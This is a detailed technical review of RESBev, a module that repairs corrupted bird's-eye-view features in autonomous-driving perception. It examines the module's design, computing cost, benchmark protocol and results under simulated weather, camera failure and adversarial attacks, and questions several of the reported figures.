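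Better training on single steps can't remove the problem completely, as *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) points out. Take a single feature that shrinks by a factor *a* at every step and then receives a random change with variance σ². A perfect predictor knows *a* but can't know the random changes, so its expected squared error after *K* steps without new observations is

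$$E_K=\sigma^2\big(1+a^2+a^4+\dots+a^{2(K-1)}\big)$$

With *a* = 0.9 and σ² = 1, the error is 1 after one step, 1.81 after two and 4.62 after ten. A loss that covers only one step would show 1 throughout.

Averaging causes further errors when the next value is a nonlinear function of the current one. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and its next value is its square. The next value is then certainly 1, but a network trained with squared error predicts the average, 0, for the current value, and squaring that gives 0. Predicting the next frame is difficult for much the same reason when averaging has turned a car at a junction into a faint car in two places.

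RESBev receives a new frame at every step, which can correct some of this error if the gate lets enough of the frame through. If all the cameras fail, the error goes uncorrected.

Other researchers deal with exposure bias by changing the history the network receives in training. In diffusion forcing, every past frame gets its own random noise level, so the network learns to predict from an imperfect history. RESBev's corrupted earlier frames have a similar effect, but fog and missing cameras don't resemble the predictor's own mistakes, such as a blurred outline or a van placed a metre too far away. Self-forcing exposes the network to those mistakes by feeding its own outputs back to it during training.

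*AR Forcing* (2026) does this for robot navigation without changing the usual loss. *Sword* (2026) uses a cache to avoid long training runs. At first, its network trains mainly on true histories while the cache fills with predicted states. Later, the network uses these predicted states as history.

BEVFormer already uses a procedure of this kind that takes little compute. For every training frame, Li and colleagues pick three others from the preceding two seconds and run the model on them in order, without computing gradients. They then compute the loss only on the training frame, so the history in training comes from the model itself, as it does on the road. RESBev could do the same by repairing a few corrupted frames before the one used to compute the loss.

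### Can the target features collapse?

Any method that predicts learned features has a trivial solution in which the encoder produces the same features for every scene. The prediction is then always right, but the features are useless. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) calls this representation collapse and attributes it to training the encoder and the predictor together.

*Latent-WAM++* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a driving system that predicts future features while learning to plan. The driving score on the NAVSIM v2 benchmark combines safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort.

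| Training | Driving score |
|---|---|
| No prediction task | 88.2 |
| Prediction without protection | 88.0 |
| Prediction with a slowly updated target encoder | 88.6 |
| Prediction with SIGReg | 88.8 |

Without protection, features from different scenes had an average cosine similarity of 0.973, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The driving score fell by only 0.2 points, so a severe collapse of this kind can go unnoticed if only the score is checked.

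The slowly updated encoder is a second copy whose weights follow a moving average of the first. It supplies the targets, which therefore can't change quickly to suit the predictor, but it added 86.6 million parameters during training and only partly prevented the collapse. SIGReg works on the features directly and lowered the similarity to 0.017. It projects the feature vectors *fᵇ* from *N* scenes onto a random direction *r* and compares them with a standard bell curve, using the average

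$$\hat\varphi(\omega)=\frac1N\sum_{b=1}^{N}e^{\,i\omega\, r\cdot f^{\,b}}$$

For a standard bell curve, this average should be close to exp(−ω²/2), which is about 0.14 at ω = 2. If the features are zero for every scene, the average is 1, and the squared difference of about 0.75 becomes a penalty.

Well-spread features don't necessarily contain useful information, though. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) warns that static backgrounds can dominate the features even with SIGReg. This could easily happen on a driving grid, where vehicles cover few cells.

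*No Gaussian Required* (2026) instead trains the network to identify the action from the states before and after it. If every state had identical features, the network could only guess. In driving, however, buildings and road markings alone would reveal the ego-motion, so the network could identify the action without representing any vehicles.

RESBev has a much lower risk of collapse. If the host's weights stay fixed, the clean features can't change, so they can't collapse. If the host keeps learning, the stop-gradient removes the most direct route to collapse, and the task loss also helps because the host can't place vehicles in the right cells if all features are identical. *LeWAM* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training on observed actions, which, like vehicle labels, don't depend on the encoder. But planning still improved more with SIGReg. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, the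 gain was 14.7 percentage points with SIGReg and 2.7 without it.

### What the host has to supply

RESBev intercepts a single tensor, the *C* × 200 × 200 array that the host model produces when it converts its images into a grid. The module returns a repaired array of the same size, which the rest of the host processes as usual. A copy of the repaired array becomes the history for the next frame and takes up about 20 megabytes at half precision when *C* is 256.

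RESBev needs a host model with a dense BEV grid, meaning one with a feature vector in every cell. The car also has to supply the ego-motion between frames. BEVFormer already uses ego-motion to align its previous grid, but LSS works on single frames, so adding RESBev to LSS also requires adding the ego-motion input and memory for the previous grid.

Training requires more access to the host model. The gradient of the task loss has to pass back through the host's task head to reach the module, and generating the FGSM and PGD examples requires gradients all the way back to the camera images. A closed host supplied without its weights wouldn't be enough for training.

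The five hosts tested across the two versions all produce dense grids, but each learns its own features. A number that helps indicate a vehicle in LSS may not do so in SimpleBEV, so a module trained for one host can't simply be reused with another. The grids may also differ. For example, BEVFormer's cells measure 51.2 centimetres instead of 50, so a 5-metre movement shifts the scene by 9.8 cells instead of 10.

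BEVFormer keeps its own previous grid, so another question is whether to store that grid before or after the repair. If it stores the unrepaired grid, its temporal attention can carry old corruption into the next frame, and RESBev then has to remove it again. Storing the repaired grid would avoid this, but BEVFormer would then receive a history unlike the history used in its training.

BEVFormer normally trains on four frames, and when it has no previous grid, it uses the current frame alone. In two-frame training, it would therefore process the earlier frame of every pair without a history, unless the training loads additional frames, whereas on the road it nearly always has one.

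Detectors with sparse object queries don't fit this design. DETR3D, for example, starts from a set of learned queries, each linked to a point in 3D space. It projects these points into the camera images, collects the image features there and turns each query into a box. It never builds a 200 × 200 grid that RESBev could compress, shift and repair.

A version for such detectors would have to predict the queries themselves, probably by moving each object according to its estimated speed. It would also need to match old queries with new ones and add objects that have just appeared. Zhuo and colleagues leave wider use with transformer-based BEV models to future work. M-BEV avoids this restriction by repairing image features, which every camera-based detector computes.

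### How plug-and-play is it?

Zhuo and colleagues call RESBev plug-and-play, and BEVDiffuser uses the same term for its training-time denoiser. The term fits RESBev's architecture, since the module connects at one point and the host model needs no redesign, but it understates the work involved.

The repair module needs a separate training run on corrupted data for each host model. The five training corruptions are fog, brightness, frame loss and two adversarial attacks, FGSM and PGD. Zhuo and colleagues train the module for 100 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 24 for BEVFormer itself. They use one A100 GPU and process 16 pairs at a time.

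The 700 training scenes of nuScenes contain roughly 28,000 labelled frames, which form about 27,300 consecutive pairs. If training uses every pair, 100 epochs process 2.7 million pairs in about 170,000 updates. The host must encode 18 images per pair, or 49 million in total, not counting the extra passes that create the attacks.

The first version claims that fine-tuning on a small number of examples (few-shot fine-tuning) is enough, which is hard to reconcile with the revised schedule. A module that already works with one host might adapt more quickly to a similar one, but showing this would require a test with a limited number of pairs.

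Neither version states that the host's weights are frozen. The revised abstract describes recovery without modifying the underlying backbone, which could refer to its weights or only to its structure. The stop-gradient hints that the encoder might be learning, since a frozen encoder wouldn't need one, but researchers often include one just to make clear which side is the target.

The scores on clean images add to the uncertainty. As the paper describes it, training always corrupts the current frame, so the module never receives a clean one. Yet on clean input, all four hosts in the revised version score 0.2 to 0.3 points higher with RESBev. Perhaps the system bypasses the module on clean input and the gain comes from slight changes to the host's weights during training, or the training may have included clean frames that the paper doesn't mention.

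If the host's weights were frozen during training, switching RESBev off restores the original perception model, so earlier safety tests of that model still apply. If the weights changed, the developer has to test the host again, and some of the improvement may come from training the host on corrupted images. Fine-tuning alone accounted for about 60% of M-BEV's gain with one camera missing. The right comparison would be a host fine-tuned on the same five corruptions without RESBev.

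### Computing cost

Zhuo and colleagues measured the cost on BEVFormer-base, the full-size version of BEVFormer, at half precision. A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations.

| BEVFormer-base | Alone | With RESBev | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 69.1 | 83.8 | +21% |
| GFLOPs per frame | 1,311 | 1,552 | +18% |
| Frames per second | 2.7 | 2.4 | −11% |

The time per frame rises from about 370 to 417 milliseconds. The frame rates are rounded, so the true increase could be anywhere from 31 to 62 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 5.8 metres between processed frames instead of 5.1. The increase is modest, but the host is already slow. The resulting 2.4 frames per second just keeps up with nuScenes' two labelled frames per second and is far below the cameras' 12.

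Using a smaller host model could offset the time RESBev adds. Li and colleagues measured BEVFormer on an older V100 GPU, where the image backbone took 391 milliseconds and the six-layer BEV encoder took 130. Cutting the encoder to one layer reduced its time to 25 milliseconds and lowered the NDS from 51.7 to 50.1. That saves more time than RESBev adds, although the measurements come from different set-ups.

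The operation count doesn't match the description of the reconstructor, in which every cell of the prior can retrieve information from every cell of the corrupted grid. Comparing one query of 256 numbers with one key takes 256 multiplications and additions, and adding up the values takes another 256. For the whole grid, this comes to

$$40{,}000\times 40{,}000\times 2\times 256\approx 8.2\times 10^{11}$$

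or 819 billion multiply-add steps. Some tools count each step as one operation and others as two, so full attention would cost either 819 or 1,638 GFLOPs. The reported increase for the entire module is only 241.

Memory is another obstacle. Eight attention heads would produce 12.8 billion weights per frame, which occupy 51 gigabytes at the 32-bit precision used in training. A batch of 16 would need more than 800 gigabytes, but the GPU has 80. Software can process the weights in blocks to avoid storing them all, but it still has to carry out the operations.

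Li and colleagues hit a similar limit when they tried global attention between the BEV grid and the camera images. They had to shrink the grid to 100 × 100 cells, use half precision and drop some image features, and training still took about 36 gigabytes of memory instead of 20.

The reconstructor therefore probably uses a less computationally intensive form of attention that the paper doesn't describe. If attention for each cell were limited to the 9 × 9 cells around it, the same calculation would take 1.7 billion steps. The decoder's filters could account for much of the remaining computation, since one layer of 3 × 3 filters with 256 inputs and outputs per cell takes about 24 billion steps at full resolution. The reported figure may also be too low, because some counting tools leave out the multiplications inside attention.

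The choice between a small attention window and full attention affects which errors the module can repair. A 9 × 9 window reaches 2 metres in each direction, which is enough to correct a van's position if the predictor has placed it a metre too far away. If fog has shifted the van's features 10 metres along the line of sight, the window wouldn't reach them, but full attention could.

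## Results under fog, darkness, noise and camera failure

Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev on fog, brightness, frame loss, and the FGSM and PGD attacks, then tested it on these five and on five others absent from training: snow, darkness, noise, camera crash and the C&W attack. Each corruption has three severity levels. They measured vehicle IoU on the nuScenes validation scenes, and the revised version of the paper adds NDS for 3D object detection.

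The vehicle IoU score leaves out pedestrians, so a repair could erase all of them without lowering it. *Simple-BEV* (Harley, Fang and colleagues, 2022) lists the classes that count as vehicles in the usual form of this task: cars, trucks, buses, trailers, construction and emergency vehicles, motorcycles and bicycles.

Three of the four unseen natural corruptions resemble ones used in training. Dark changes the brightness of the image, as bright does. Fog lays something pale over the picture, as snow does, and a camera crash removes images, as frame loss does. Noise has no close match in training, except perhaps the attacks, which also make small changes to many pixel values.

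### Borrowed corruptions, different rules

The protocol comes from RoboBEV, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, which tested 33 existing models under eight natural corruptions at three severities. Applying every corruption and severity to 6,019 labelled frames, each with six camera images, produced 866,736 corrupted images. For each corruption, the resilience rate, which is the same quantity as retention, is the average score over the three severities divided by the clean score.

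Zhuo and colleagues keep six of the eight corruptions and add noise and the attacks. They leave out motion blur and colour quantisation, which stores each colour with fewer bits. Motion blur would have been a useful test because nothing in RESBev's training resembles it and it sharply reduces performance. In RoboBEV, it lowered BEVFormer's NDS to 52% of the clean level, while camera crash lowered it to 61%.

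RESBev trains on three of the corruptions in the RoboBEV benchmark. Xie and colleagues consider it improper to train a model on the benchmark's corruptions and then use the benchmark to judge its robustness, since the benchmark is meant to test how a design copes with corruptions it wasn't trained on. Training on them is a sensible way to build a repair module, but it means RESBev's results can't be compared directly with RoboBEV's published scores.

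The severity levels also differ. RoboBEV's mildest dark setting halves every pixel value, while the mildest in the RESBev tests darkens the image by only 15%. Zhuo and colleagues say they chose their levels to avoid performance drops large enough to make the results unreliable.

### A surprisingly steep fall without repair

Darkening the images by 15% nevertheless cuts the IoU of unrepaired LSS from 33.03% to 11.76%. This drop is hard to explain given RoboBEV's results. The table compares LSS in Zhuo and colleagues' tests with two models in RoboBEV: CVT, which marks vehicles without estimating depth, and BEVDet, a detector that estimates depth much as LSS does. All figures are retention without repair.

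| Corruption | CVT in RoboBEV (IoU) | BEVDet in RoboBEV (NDS) | LSS in RESBev's tests (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 79% | 68% | 30% |
| Fog | 71% | 65% | 30% |
| Camera crash | 57% | 66% | 31% |
| Dark | 57% | 29% | 25% |
| Snow | 51% | 17% | 31% |
| Frame loss | 49% | 51% | 32% |

Part of the difference is expected. Xie and colleagues found that models that estimate depth generally degrade more, and that depth errors are largest in snow and darkness. But these errors would produce an uneven pattern like BEVDet's, with heavy losses in snow and darkness and moderate ones in fog and bright light, whereas LSS loses about 70% of its score whichever corruption is applied.

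Choosing the severities by hand could explain why the corruptions do similar damage, but it doesn't as easily explain why a slight darkening is so harmful. Another possibility is a mismatch in how the corrupted images enter the host. Philion and Fidler, for example, shrink and crop each image to 128 × 352 pixels, so one pixel of the network's input covers about 20 camera pixels. If the shrinking averages those pixels, it reduces noise added beforehand by a factor of more than four, but noise added afterwards reaches the network at full strength. A skipped or repeated preprocessing step could worsen the results under every corruption by a similar amount. This is speculation, and only the code could confirm it or rule it out.

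The question matters because RESBev's gains are measured from LSS's score without repair. In darkness, the repair raises LSS from 8.11% to 28.36%, a gain of 20 points. If LSS without repair had kept 57% of its clean score, as CVT did, the gain would have been about 9 points. In fog it would have been 5 points instead of 18, and in bright light about 2.

### The repaired scores

Each cell gives the vehicle IoU in per cent, averaged over the three severities of natural corruption, without and with RESBev.

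| Corruption | LSS | SimpleBEV | GaussianLSS | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 → 33.3 | 55.7 → 55.9 | 42.8 → 43.1 | 46.7 → 47.0 |
| Fog (seen) | 9.9 → 28.4 | 17.2 → 33.8 | 24.3 → 32.0 | 25.3 → 38.9 |
| Bright (seen) | 9.8 → 28.4 | 17.6 → 33.8 | 24.0 → 31.9 | 25.7 → 38.7 |
| Frame loss (seen) | 10.7 → 28.3 | 17.7 → 33.7 | 14.7 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 38.8 |
| Snow (unseen) | 10.3 → 28.4 | 17.4 → 33.7 | 16.1 → 32.1 | 28.1 → 38.9 |
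| Camera crash (unseen) | 10.1 → 28.3 | 17.3 → 33.7 | 13.4 → 31.6 | 27.5 → 39.7 |
| Noise (unseen) | 8.6 → 28.3 | 17.6 → 33.8 | 16.7 → 31.4 | 21.6 → 39.3 |
| Dark (unseen) | 8.1 → 28.4 | 16.3 → 33.8 | 17.7 → 32.0 | 28.1 → 39.8 |
| Average retention | 29% → 86% | 31% → 61% | 42% → 74% | 56% → 84% |

RESBev improves every host under every corruption and does as well on unseen corruptions as on seen ones. FIERY, which appears only in the first version, improves on average from 13.7% to 31.6%, or from 24% to 55% of its clean score.

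The paper's averages differ slightly because they cover all five seen corruptions, including the two attacks. Across these five, LSS averages 29.02% (88% retention) and SimpleBEV averages 32.80% (59% retention).

With RESBev, SimpleBEV's repaired map is about 5 points more accurate than LSS's, which matters more for driving than LSS's higher retention. SimpleBEV retains a smaller share of its clean score because that score is higher. RoboBEV shows the same effect. The detector Sparse4D has a clean NDS of 54.4 and keeps 55% of it on average under corruption, while DETR3D starts at 42.2 and keeps 71%, so both average 29.9 despite DETR3D's higher retention.

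The choice of host model can also matter more than adding RESBev. In the mildest snow, BEVFormer without RESBev scores 32.85%, higher than the 28.44% LSS scores with it.

### Doubts about two of the clean scores

SimpleBEV's retention depends on whether 55.70%, the clean score in the RESBev tables, is the right one. Harley and colleagues report 47.4% for SimpleBEV with cameras alone. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists the same camera-only score and gives 55.7% for the version that also uses radar, which matches the RESBev figure.

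If Zhuo and colleagues ran the camera-only model but took the clean figure from the wrong line of an earlier table, the average retention under natural corruption would be 71% instead of 61%. That mistake wouldn't explain the clean score of 55.91% with RESBev, which they must have measured themselves.

If the RESBev tests did use radar, SimpleBEV's average of about 17% without repair is surprisingly low, because fog on a camera lens doesn't affect radar. In *Minimizing Occlusion Effect*, partly blocking the cameras lowered the camera-and-radar model's score only from 55.7% to 49.6%. The damage in the two experiments differs, but such a large drop would still be odd with a working radar.

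FIERY's clean score of 57.60% is also too high for the standard task. FIERY appeared in 2021, and in mid-2022 Harley and colleagues wrote that camera-only methods had reached 44.4%. The FIERY score probably comes from a different set-up, such as a smaller area around the car. If so, its 55% retention may be based on scores from two different tasks, as may the first version's claim that repaired FIERY falls so far short of the clean model.

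### Comparison with other methods

The revised paper compares RESBev with DiffBEV, which denoises BEV features with a diffusion model. DiffBEV scores 38.90% on clean images and 28.10% under corruption, so it retains 72% of its clean score. LSS with RESBev scores less than a point higher under corruption, although it starts from a clean score almost 6 points lower.

A gap of less than a point between two different networks is weak evidence that one method is better. Harley and colleagues found that changing only the image resolution and training batch size can shift vehicle IoU by more than 10 points, while the best and worst ways of lifting image features onto the grid differ by only about 4. The training also differed, since DiffBEV learned to remove Gaussian noise from features and RESBev trained on the corruptions used in the test. Unless Zhuo and colleagues retrained DiffBEV on those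 corruptions too, RESBev had an advantage in the comparison.

For detection with BEVFormer, the reported NDS is 51.11 with RESBev and 44.08 with BEVDiffuser. BEVDiffuser's denoiser is removed before deployment, so this mostly compares BEVFormer plus a repair module with a better-trained BEVFormer that has none. It doesn't show that predicting features from past frames repairs them better than diffusion does.

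The first version instead used GraphBEV, a detector that combines cameras with lidar, a laser scanner. GraphBEV's score falls from 61.47% to 28.00% in a camera crash and to 27.01% in darkness, so RESBev beats it with every host. But lidar works in the dark and doesn't need the cameras. In RoboBEV, the camera-and-lidar model BEVFusion kept 98% of its clean NDS in a camera crash and 95% in darkness with working lidar. GraphBEV's large drops suggest that it ran without usable lidar data, or that something else went wrong in the set-up.

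None of these methods is the most informative rival, which would be the same host trained on corrupted images without a repair module. Xie and colleagues tried this with BEVFormer on RoboBEV's corruptions:

| Corruption | NDS, ordinary training | NDS, trained on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Snow | 18.6 | 38.1 |
| Dark | 25.2 | 36.4 |
| Fog | 40.7 | 43.8 |
| Camera crash | 31.5 | 32.7 |
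| Frame loss | 30.2 | 30.7 |

The training doubled the score in snow without lowering it on clean images. It hardly helped with missing cameras, because training can't recover what no camera recorded. A module with a memory should therefore have its clearest advantage when cameras are missing. For snow and darkness, the training data alone might provide much of RESBev's gain over an ordinary host.

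### Why detection recovers and segmentation doesn't

BEVFormer's clean NDS in RoboBEV is 51.7. If Zhuo and colleagues used the same full-size model, RESBev restores it to about 99% of its clean NDS. On vehicle IoU, BEVFormer recovers to only 84% of its clean level. The host model is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the two tasks use the features and how they are scored.

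Small position errors lower IoU much more than NDS. If the repair shifts a correctly marked, 2-metre-wide car sideways by 0.25 metres, its IoU drops from 100% to 78%. DETR3D's average position error in RoboBEV is already 0.76 metres, and an independent error of 0.25 metres would raise it to roughly 0.80. Since position error has a weight of one tenth in NDS, this would lower the score by only 0.4 points. Average precision might also drop a little, mainly at the strictest distance threshold of 0.5 metres.

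Faint features, which a predictor produces when it spreads its prediction over several possible positions, also harm detection less than segmentation. A car vanishes from the segmentation map if its cells fall just below the 50% cut-off, but average precision, the detection score, has no fixed cut-off. It depends on whether correct boxes rank above false ones, so it does not change if the repair lowers the confidence of all boxes by the same factor.

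BEVFormer's detection head is probably also less sensitive to blurred outlines. It combines features from several places on the grid for each box, while segmentation has to classify every cell.

A recovery to 99% leaves little room for missed objects, which lower both scores. It also requires good velocity estimates, and Xie and colleagues found that corruption makes velocity errors much larger, even when the lighting changes only mildly. The detection head may have adapted to repaired features during training, in which case some of the recovery comes from retraining the host. Separate figures for average precision and each of the five error terms would show which explanation is right.

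### Nearly the same score for every corruption

Across seven natural corruptions at three severity levels, SimpleBEV with RESBev scores between 33.64% and 33.91%. Without RESBev, it scores between 11.24% and 23.88%. In snow and camera crashes, the repaired score rises slightly as the corruption gets worse. Results for LSS are similar, with repaired scores between 28.21% and 28.46%.

Zhuo and colleagues take the good results on unseen corruptions as evidence that RESBev has learned how scenes develop over time rather than memorised the training corruptions. On this view, the constant scores are a success because the module recovers the scene equally well from any kind of corruption.

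SimpleBEV stays about 22 points below its clean score in both thin and thick fog. True invariance of that kind should bring the score close to the clean one at least in thin fog, which leaves most of the information in the image. A module that could handle thick fog would handle thin fog easily.

A simpler explanation for the flat scores is that the module relies on history. If it makes little use of a frame that looks damaged, its output depends mostly on the previous frame, which is presumably the same in every test. The type of corruption would then matter little, whether or not the module was trained on it. The transfer to unseen corruptions would be real but modest, because the module would only have to detect that a frame isn't clean, which is much easier than restoring it.

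The current frame may contribute a little, since the full module beats prediction alone by a few points and BEVFormer does slightly better in camera crashes (39.7%) than in frame loss (38.8%). But the scores look far more like the result of a good prediction from the past than of a recovered image.

This is a practical problem if the module switches abruptly from using a frame to ignoring it. For example, if a light drizzle lowered SimpleBEV from 55.7% to 45% and triggered the switch, RESBev would make the map worse by returning about 34%. None of the published severities is mild enough to show whether this happens, but increasing the fog gradually from zero would.

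### Fifty damaged frames in a row

The first version of the paper tests recursive reconstruction, in which RESBev builds on its own earlier repairs, over 10 corrupted frames, and the revised version extends the test to 50. The scores for the first frame match those of LSS in the main results, so LSS is presumably the host:

| Corruption | 1st frame | 10th | 30th | 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 28.35% | 27.86% | 27.81% | 27.80% |
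| Camera crash | 28.34% | 28.00% | 27.91% | 27.79% |
| Noise | 28.27% | 27.98% | 27.81% | 27.80% |
| Dark | 28.36% | 27.93% | 27.95% | 27.88% |

The declines are very small and occur mostly in the first ten frames. Scores fall by a similar amount over ten frames in fog and bright light. Under frame loss, the score rises slightly, from 28.33% to 28.48%. This would make sense if different images are lost each time, so that the system gradually receives images from every direction again.

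RESBev's result is better than other work would suggest. Xie and colleagues measured how far BEVFormer's features drift from clean ones over consecutive corrupted frames. The error grew over time, although using information from earlier frames still helped at every step. RESBev's design might limit this growth, but the test conditions could also explain much of the result.

In the first version of their paper, Zhuo and colleagues start the sequence with a clean frame. In the revised version, they say that all frames are corrupted, yet the scores for the first and tenth frames are identical to the old ones. The two descriptions can't both be right, because the starting point greatly affects what the module can restore. Suppose a camera crash leaves only the front camera working. If the previous frame was clean, the module already has information about the van behind the car and has to keep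 track of it. If the crash was there from the start, the van has never been in any image, and the module can't predict it from past frames.

The clean start is far more plausible. A system that had never received a clean view would struggle to score 28.34% on the first frame of a camera crash, which is 86% of LSS's score with all its cameras. The main results have the same first-frame scores, so they depend on a clean history too.

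The time covered by 50 steps is also unclear. The 150 validation scenes last 20 seconds each and contain 6,019 labelled frames, or about 40 per scene at two frames per second. A sequence with one clean and 50 corrupted frames would need 51 labelled frames and last 25 seconds, so the test can't have used consecutive labelled frames from a single scene.

It could have used the raw camera images, which arrive 12 times per second. Fifty steps would then take about 4 seconds, and 10 steps less than one. At 16 km/h, the average speed in nuScenes, the car would travel less than 19 metres in 50 steps, so more than 80% of the grid would still show ground that was visible in the clean frame, and parked vehicles would still be there. A nearly flat score over 4 seconds is a good result, but it is much easier to achieve than one over 25 seconds, by which time a car at that speed would have left the original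 grid.

If the test used camera images, only about one step in six has labels, and each step is much shorter than the half second between labelled frames. Zhuo and colleagues would need to explain how they handled both. A plot of IoU against seconds since the last clean frame at different driving speeds would be far more useful than a count of steps.

### Same results, different method

The results for LSS, SimpleBEV and GaussianLSS also stayed identical between the versions, although the descriptions of the reconstructor and training objective changed. Even retraining the same model with a different random seed usually changes the decimals.

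Zhuo and colleagues may have trained the modules once and later corrected only the description, in which case they had no reason to rerun the experiments. The revised text would then be the correct one, and the reported numbers would still be valid.

The other possibility is that the method did change and the old numbers stayed in the tables, in which case the results would belong to a design that the current paper no longer describes. The new BEVFormer results don't resolve this, because the paper dropped FIERY when it added them and there are no earlier BEVFormer scores to compare them with. Either way, a reader who wants to rebuild RESBev can't be certain which version of the method produced the scores.

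### From simulated damage to real weather

A method that scores well on unseen simulated corruptions may still fail in real weather. In one of the few direct checks, Xie and colleagues trained the camera detector FCOS3D on daytime images and tested it on real night scenes, where its NDS fell from 38.7 to 8.5. Adding simulated corruptions to the training data raised the night score to 12.5. In a similar test with dry and rainy scenes, the rain score rose from 32.0 to 33.0, compared with 38.5 in dry conditions.

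They see the 46% relative improvement at night as support for their simulations, and it does show that training on simulated damage helps. But the method closed only about 13% of the gap between night and day, and 15% of the gap between rain and dry weather. Real nights have headlights, reflections and unlit pedestrians, which darkening images of a sunny street doesn't reproduce.

Real weather also deprives RESBev of its best resource, a clean previous frame. Fog rarely arrives within half a second, so by the time it is thick enough to hide a van, the previous frame is foggy too. The published tests are closer to a sudden failure, such as a camera cutting out or mud splashing on the lens. The results are encouraging for those cases, but they provide very little evidence about a long drive in fog or at night.

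nuScenes itself would allow a first real test. Its rain and night scenes have no clean counterparts, but they do have labelled vehicles, and IoU and NDS need nothing more. The whole scene is usually affected, so this would also show how RESBev performs without a clean start. Neither version reports such a test.

Results on other datasets are also missing. All the tests use the same six-camera arrangement in Boston and Singapore, where the cars drove slowly. On a motorway at 120 km/h, a car moves almost 17 metres between labelled frames, or a sixth of the grid, and oncoming vehicles move twice as far relative to it. Training data from slow city traffic gives a predictor few examples of such large movements.

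The largest gap in the evidence is still newly appearing vehicles, which barely affect overall IoU. When the car is travelling at 16 km/h, about 2% of the grid is new ground after half a second. If vehicles were spread evenly across the grid, a system could miss every vehicle on the new ground and lose less than one point of IoU.

An outside group could check most of these results, because the RoboBEV toolkit and the code for LSS and SimpleBEV are public. As of October 2026, however, there appears to be no independent replication of RESBev and no public release of its code or trained weights.

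## Results under adversarial attack

RESBev improves the vehicle map of every tested host under all three attacks, including C&W, which it was not trained on. Zhuo and colleagues run each attack at three strengths: FGSM, which takes a single step; PGD, which takes many steps; and C&W, which looks for the smallest successful change. The table gives vehicle IoU in per cent, averaged over the three strengths, without and with RESBev. The last column gives the score from the prediction alone.

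| Host model | FGSM | PGD | C&W | Prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 10.28 → 28.42 | 9.17 → 31.47 | 8.78 → 30.80 | 26.67 |
| SimpleBEV | 13.23 → 31.09 | 11.89 → 31.65 | 11.43 → 30.61 | 30.11 |
| GaussianLSS | 9.91 → 31.43 | 7.72 → 31.09 | 5.97 → 31.24 | 29.16 |
| BEVFormer | 21.54 → 38.78 | 18.68 → 38.90 | 17.56 → 39.67 | 35.48 |
| FIERY | 11.89 → 32.46 | 8.03 → 32.44 | 12.61 → 31.31 | 29.79 |

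Without RESBev, the mildest FGSM attack cuts LSS's score from 33.03% to 13.87%, and the strongest C&W attack cuts GaussianLSS's to 3.80%. RESBev restores LSS to between 86% and 95% of its clean score, but restores SimpleBEV to only about 56% of its own.

SimpleBEV with RESBev scores 55.91% on clean frames, and each attack lowers that score by about 25 points. RESBev prevents a collapse, but the vehicle map still loses nearly half its accuracy.

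The scores also change little when the attack continues. Over ten consecutive attacked frames, the repaired score, presumably for LSS, falls from 31.47% to 30.93% under PGD and rises from 28.42% to 28.58% under FGSM. Under C&W, it falls from 30.80% to 30.13% over 50 frames.

The meaning of BEVFormer's repaired NDS of 51.11 depends on which task the attack targeted. An attack designed to erase cells from the vehicle map follows the gradient of the segmentation head and may do little to a detection head. Testing how well repair protects detection requires an attack on the detection loss and NDS scores under that attack with and without repair.

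### Why predicting from the past blunts an attack

An attack on the current frame can't alter the predicted prior, so it can affect the vehicle map only through the features that the gate α lets in. If the gate is fixed at zero and the history is clean, SimpleBEV is guaranteed to score 30.11% under any attack on the current frame, regardless of method or budget. Few defences offer a similar guarantee, but it has a serious drawback, because the car ignores every new frame and misses whatever has just appeared.

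The complete module scores between 0.5 and 4.8 points more than the prediction alone in the attack tests, but the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the prediction gives a van a vehicle score of 2 (a probability of 88%), and the attacked features would lower that score by 10 if the gate were fully open. With a gate of 0.1, the score falls to 1 and the van stays on the map at 73%, but with a gate of 0.3, it falls to −1, or 27%, and the van disappears. Since the attacker can also influence the gate, the complete module could do much worse than the prediction alone.

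A hard cap on the gate would bound the damage, but it would also stop the module from using the good frames that SimpleBEV needs to improve from about 30% to 56%.

The published scores therefore assume that the history is clean and that the attacker doesn't target the repair module. A clean history is less plausible for an attack than for a sudden fault, since someone who can alter one frame of the digital camera stream can probably alter the next. The tests on consecutive frames relax the first assumption after a clean start, but they still assume that the attacker doesn't target the repair module.

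### What counts as evidence for a defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets out how to test a defence. Researchers should first state a threat model covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. They should then assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have long followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, which allows only the key to be secret.

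Worst-case tests are useful even if, as Carlini and colleagues suspect, attackers have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A targeted search for failures is far more likely to find it.

The most important part of the evaluation is an adaptive attack, which is computed against the whole defended system. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", because standard attacks were tuned on older models and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to its security. For RESBev, an adaptive attacker would follow the gradient from the final vehicle map back through the gate, the attention step and the host to the camera images. Zhuo and colleagues don't specify in either version of the paper whether their gradients pass through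 the repair module. If the gradients stop at the host, the published scores measure robustness against an attacker who doesn't know that RESBev is there.

Many published defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the harmful inputs. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then circumvented thirteen more defences, even though their developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Each new attack began with a close reading of the defence to find out why it might fail, a step that a standard attack package can't replace.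 The paper leaves open that some of the underlying ideas might improve robustness if a stronger evaluation supported them.

RESBev has no obvious intention to hide gradients. All its described parts are differentiable, since training depends on that. But Athalye and colleagues found that defences can also spoil gradients by accident, and two features of RESBev could do so:

1. A nearly closed gate multiplies the gradient by a very small number. FGSM and PGD use only the sign, so this does no harm until rounding turns the number into zero.
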